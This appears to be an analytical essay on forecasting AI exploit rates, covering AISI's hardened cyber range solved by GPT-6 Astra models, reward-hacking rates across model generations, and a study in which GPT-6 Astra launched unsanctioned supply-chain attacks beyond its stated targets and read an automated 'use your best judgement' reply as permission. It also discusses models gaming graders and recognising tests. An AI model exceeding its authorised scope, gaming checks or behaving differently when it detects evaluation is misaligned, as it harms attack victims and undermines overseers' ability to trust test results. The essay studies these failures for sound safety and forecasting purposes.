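AISI saw an abrupt change of this kind in 2026. It had spent five months building its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that two newer OpenAI models solved it, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished and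 GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

AISI had asked the models to break in, so Sol was presumably not holding back when it failed. If Sol also had 12 attempts, failing all of them would put a 95% upper confidence bound of 22% on its success rate. That bound may well have been fair for Sol, but the next model's success rate was close to 100%.

The test favoured the models in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody defended the network during the attacks, and that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. These are good reasons not to expect the same success against a well-defended company. But if all three models faced the same network, these advantages don't explain why Sol failed and its successors succeeded.

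Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which suggests that their clean records from that period may not predict how they would fare against newer AI systems.

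Safeguards also improve between generations. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. For a later generation of models they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long, though they still found some way past every system they tested. Someone who had seen only the earlier results could have correctly forecast that testers would get past the later models, but would have been wrong to assume it would take no longer than before.

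### Whether optimisation searches like an attacker

Security engineers treat one exploit as decisive because they assume that someone is looking for an input that defeats the safeguard. That assumption is right for burglars and hackers, but people disagree about whether it is right for a training process or for an agent that is only trying to complete a task.

In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky argues that a strong optimiser produces many of the same failures as an intelligent attacker, even though an AI system isn't an adversary if everything goes well. A strong optimiser is a process that searches widely for whatever scores highest on some criterion. Anyone who expects a criterion to lead to a certain result is implicitly claiming that every other possible result scores lower, so a single higher-scoring alternative refutes the claim.

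For example, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI system whose goal was to compress its sensory data better would do science and make art. Arbital objects that it would score much higher by setting up devices that encrypt long streams of zeros and then reveal the key. Each stream would look random until the key arrived, and then it would compress to almost nothing. Schmidhuber had compared science and art with doing nothing, and had apparently not searched for the highest-scoring strategy.

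Surviving past attacks doesn't prove that a design will withstand the next one, so Yudkowsky's side takes even harmless anomalies seriously. The programmers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat any crash as a possible security flaw because it shows that the program can enter a state they didn't intend. By the same reasoning, the coding agent's one edit would matter even if nobody had used the broken function, because it showed that an agent can get a high score without producing a working function. A stronger agent might find more ways to do this.

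Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replies that training usually involves no adversary. The mathematical rules that adjust a network have no goal of defeating the developer, and normally nobody is looking for flaws in the training method. He accepts that if developers created a misaligned AI system, it would be an adversary and security reasoning would apply. He also thinks that developers have made great progress against specification gaming. Large models learn a lot from their initial training on text, including how to generalise sensibly from limited instructions, so they are less likely to exploit an accidental shortcut.

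One answer to Pope is that a search can find flaws without anyone intending it to. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, considers training set-ups in which one AI system scores another. Fooling the scorer is then part of what training rewards, and the "adversary" may simply be gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps. Lyu and colleagues trained a small mathematics model that learned to exploit a planted loophole within 60 steps of ordinary training, which supports this answer. But the model did not learn to exploit loopholes that it hardly ever tried, which supports Pope.

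So Yudkowsky's argument depends on the premise that future systems, or the processes that train them, will try enough different actions to reach the loopholes. Pope's depends on the premise that what a model has already learned keeps its attempts close to what the developer wanted, and will continue to do so as models get stronger. Neither premise follows from the observation that training has no intentions.

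Pope's concession has become more important since agents began doing long tasks by themselves. An agent can search for flaws while it works, however it was trained. Many of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack were looking for a way to cheat because they couldn't solve their tasks honestly. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that agents will search for flaws when they have hard tasks and access to a grader or a network. That assumption is less safe for a model being trained on problems it can mostly solve.

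Other critics of the security mindset object that people notice failures and overlook successes. Experts get credit for warnings that come true, and most people soon forget the ones that don't, so experts have an incentive to list everything that could conceivably go wrong. These critics would give credit only for failures that somebody has demonstrated.

This is a strong objection to estimating exploit rates from famous cases, but it doesn't apply to a particular exploit that the company can replay. The remedy also has a drawback. Some failures are harmless only because the systems are weak, so the harmful versions can't occur until stronger systems exist. To forecast later successes from today's unreported ones, the critics must assume that future systems and tasks will resemble today's. Their opponents need some evidence that failures will get worse as systems get stronger, and listing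 more failures of weak systems won't provide it.

Some evidence suggests that greater ability doesn't remove flaws by itself. Researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and it won 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo. The same attack worked on two other Go programs, so an exploit of one system predicted exploits of others, though all three were similar in design and played the same game.

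*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* goes further and divides defences against such attacks into those that people have broken and those that nobody has yet made a concerted effort to break. This reasonably summarises a discouraging record, but as a forecast it is as vague as the "sufficiently motivated attacker" that Herley criticised, because it doesn't specify how much effort counts as concerted.

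### Exploit rates have risen and fallen

In Thaman's benchmark, the exploit rates of Anthropic's Sonnet models rose and then fell across generations, which makes forecasting harder than a steady trend would.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard jobs | Exploit rate, harder jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |

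The exploit rate on standard jobs rose 6.5-fold between the first two models. Another such rise would have put the rate at about 25% for the next model Thaman tested, but that model had no recorded exploits. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If each model had about 275 observations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate means about 11 exploits. If it and the newer model exploited equally often, all 11 would come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet only about once in 2,000 times. This calculation treats the steps of each job as independent, so it somewhat exaggerates the evidence.

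OpenAI's rates rose instead, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3, in order of release. Thaman thinks the kind of training matters more than the release date. At all four developers in his benchmark, models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher exploit rates, and he counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet as such a model by comparison with Sonnet 4.5. Most of these models also differ in many other ways, so the pattern doesn't establish the cause. It does suggest that forecasters should find out how a developer trained its next model before extrapolating from earlier rates.

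A safeguard can affect the exploit rate as much as the choice of model does. Thaman also ran the jobs in a hardened environment, with stricter checks and less access to files. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the models succeeded at their tasks about as often as before. An eightfold reduction would outweigh the increase in exploit rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

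### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI found a large increase in unsanctioned attacks between two OpenAI models in a simulation it built after the summer's incidents. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave models hard hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The instructions named certain networks as targets. AISI tested whether a model would go beyond them and attack an open-source software project on the internet to try to get malicious code into the target. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nobody was at risk. AISI had again switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

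*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. The difference between Astra and Sol is too large to be due to chance. Even if the five runs of each scenario count as only one independent observation, giving about 90 in total, the 95% intervals are roughly 20% to 40% for Astra and 2% to 14% for Sol.

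It is harder to tell whether willingness or skill has increased. A run counted at this stage only if the model got far enough. Many runs ended while the model was still trying to create a fake account, because it couldn't solve a simulated CAPTCHA or get a disposable email address before it ran out of turns. Souly and colleagues therefore call the rates lower bounds. If Sol was equally willing but worse at CAPTCHAs, part of the gap would be a difference in skill. The distinction makes no difference to the victim, but it matters for forecasting because skill has been rising steadily, while willingness seems to depend on training.

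Instructions had a larger effect than the change of model. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs. The added sentence reduced the rate by a factor of more than six, while the gap between Astra and Sol is a factor of less than five. The 4 remaining attempts show that a clear instruction is not enough to prevent such attacks.

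OpenAI reports the opposite ranking from its own tests, with Astra less likely than Sol overall to violate security and safety restrictions. The two results are compatible if the tests covered different tasks. Suppose Sol breaks a restriction in 2% of ordinary tasks and Astra in 1% (invented figures), and both behave in hard hacking tasks as they did at AISI. If hard hacking tasks make up 1% of the work, the overall rates are 2.0% for Sol and 1.3% for Astra. If they make up 5%, the rates are 2.2% and 2.4%, and the ranking reverses. Which model is safer for a buyer therefore depends on the tasks it will be given.

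The simulation also tests whether past exploits help to find future ones. AISI designed its scenarios around the incidents, and in its own incident an Anthropic model had taken most of the unsanctioned actions. Astra, from another developer, then made similar attacks, so the earlier exploits were a useful guide to where the next model might fail. But in 82% of runs on the ten scenarios, Astra also asked for permission to do something specific, which the earlier OpenAI models, Sol and GPT-5.5, never did. It always got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it took this as permission. Nobody could have estimated from the earlier models' records how Astra would treat that reply. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers spotting failures which no earlier model has shown an open technical question.

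### How much two generations of data can show

Suppose one forecaster thinks the exploit rate doubles with each new generation of models and another thinks it halves. The present generation exploits a certain safeguard 4 times in 1,000 runs. This result can't favour either forecaster, because both theories predict how the rate changes, not its current level. Another million runs of the same model would measure the present rate very precisely but still wouldn't show which forecaster is right.

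One set of runs from the next generation could separate them. Suppose that the first rate is known to be 0.4%, so that the next should be 0.8% if it doubles and 0.2% if it halves. If the next model produces 8 exploits in 1,000 independent runs, the likelihood ratio is

(0.008 ÷ 0.002)^8 × (0.992 ÷ 0.998)^992 ≈ 165.

The result favours doubling by about 165 to one. Other results would be less decisive.

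| Exploits in the next 1,000 runs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 416 to 1 for halving |
| 2 | 26 to 1 for halving |
| 4 | 1.6 to 1 for halving |
| 5 | 2.5 to 1 for doubling |
| 8 | 165 to 1 for doubling |

Here clean runs can be stronger evidence than exploits. A thousand clean runs from the new model would favour the halving forecast more strongly than eight exploits would favour the doubling forecast, because both forecasters expected some exploits, and the one who forecast doubling expected about eight.

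The 165 depends on two generous assumptions. One is that the first rate is known. If the company has only seen 4 exploits in its first 1,000 runs, the true rate could easily have been 0.2% or 0.7%. It then has 12 exploits altogether, 4 from the old model and 8 from the new one. If the rate doubled, each of the 12 had a two-thirds chance of coming from the new model, and if it halved, a one-third chance. The ratio is

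(2/3)^8 × (1/3)^4 ÷ [(1/3)^8 × (2/3)^4] = 2^4 = 16.

Uncertainty about the starting point has reduced 165 to 16.

The other assumption is that the rate must either double or halve. A third forecaster might think it stays at 0.4%. Even if the first rate is known, 8 exploits favour doubling over no change by less than five to one, which would hardly be enough to convince someone with good reason to expect no change.

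A single doubling also would not establish that the rate will keep doubling. A rate of 0.4% can double only seven times, because an eighth doubling would take it past 100%, and the Sonnet models show how soon the pattern can end. Testing a theory about model generations requires data from many of them, and 1,000 runs of one model cover only one generation.

### When a model recognises the test

Clean tests may also fail to carry over because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model detects 90% of tests and never exploits anything in those. Then only about 100 of 1,000 clean runs are informative about its behaviour elsewhere, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the exploit rate of 3% instead of 0.3%.

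Keeping an agent from recognizing its environment can be hard. AISI ran an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform and took steps to hide this from the agent. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research.

Tests can also overstate how readily a model would attack real targets, because it may be more willing to attack targets it thinks are fake. Souly and colleagues believe this may have driven some of Astra's attacks, and perhaps part of the increase since Sol, because Astra reasoned more often than Sol that the environment was a simulation. But Astra also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its reasons for suspicion were wrong. For example, it called a 64-character string fake because it had counted 63 characters. Its talk of simulation may therefore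 have been an excuse for the attacks rather than their cause.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note to caution that seeing no failures in tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI asks readers to also consider the model's remaining failures, its awareness of evaluations and the limits of monitoring.

### What a testable forecast has to name

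AISI's prediction about Zero Energy could be tested because it specified a class of models, a safeguard and a period, and it was clearly wrong before the year was over. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes forecasts that are much harder to check. It gives a 20% chance that researchers will make AI systems robust against catastrophic attacks before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that they will do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will. These numbers are useful as a statement of opinion, but the paper gives no date for the arrival of transformative AI, and no observation could confirm that researchers will never succeed.

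A forecast can depend heavily on which models it covers. If ten developers each release a model next year, and each model independently has a 10% chance of defeating a safeguard, the chance that at least one of them does is 65%. A company that will use only one of the ten models needs the 10% figure, but if attackers can choose among all ten, the company needs the 65% figure. Models that anyone can download deserve separate mention because developers can't monitor their use or switch them off. AISI found that the leading downloadable models were only 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking ability.

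The forecast also needs a limit on search effort. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least half of these solutions would have counted as failures. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the median fell to 15.4 hours and $168, so a forecast that assumes a fixed budget may fail a few months later because the same budget buys more searching. AISI has also found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes how fast frontier AI appears to improve.

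Identifying a safeguard includes specifying its version and configuration. AISI could have defended its prediction by arguing that the misconfigured router made the network easier than the one it had in mind, but it didn't. It plans a new version in which the models don't start with the extra access, and a prediction about that version would have to be tested separately.

A forecast has to include the number of uses, because small risks add up, and the time period, because models, prices and safeguards change over time. It should also specify who will look for exploits and what will count as one.

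The engineer might make this forecast about the new checker: "By the end of 2027, at least one of the three coding agents on our shortlist will get a false pass from the write-protected checker, in 1,000 jobs like our present ones, with up to two hours for each job." A second grader would confirm any false pass. Suppose the engineer gives this a probability of 30% and the manager gives it 2%. If an agent gets a false pass, the result favours her judgement over his by 15 to one. If none does, it favours his by 0.98 to 0.70, or 1.4 to one. The manager would need about eight such forecasts to end without a false pass to offset a single exploit, but this forecast can give him such a result, unlike the engineer's earlier claim that another loophole exists somewhere.
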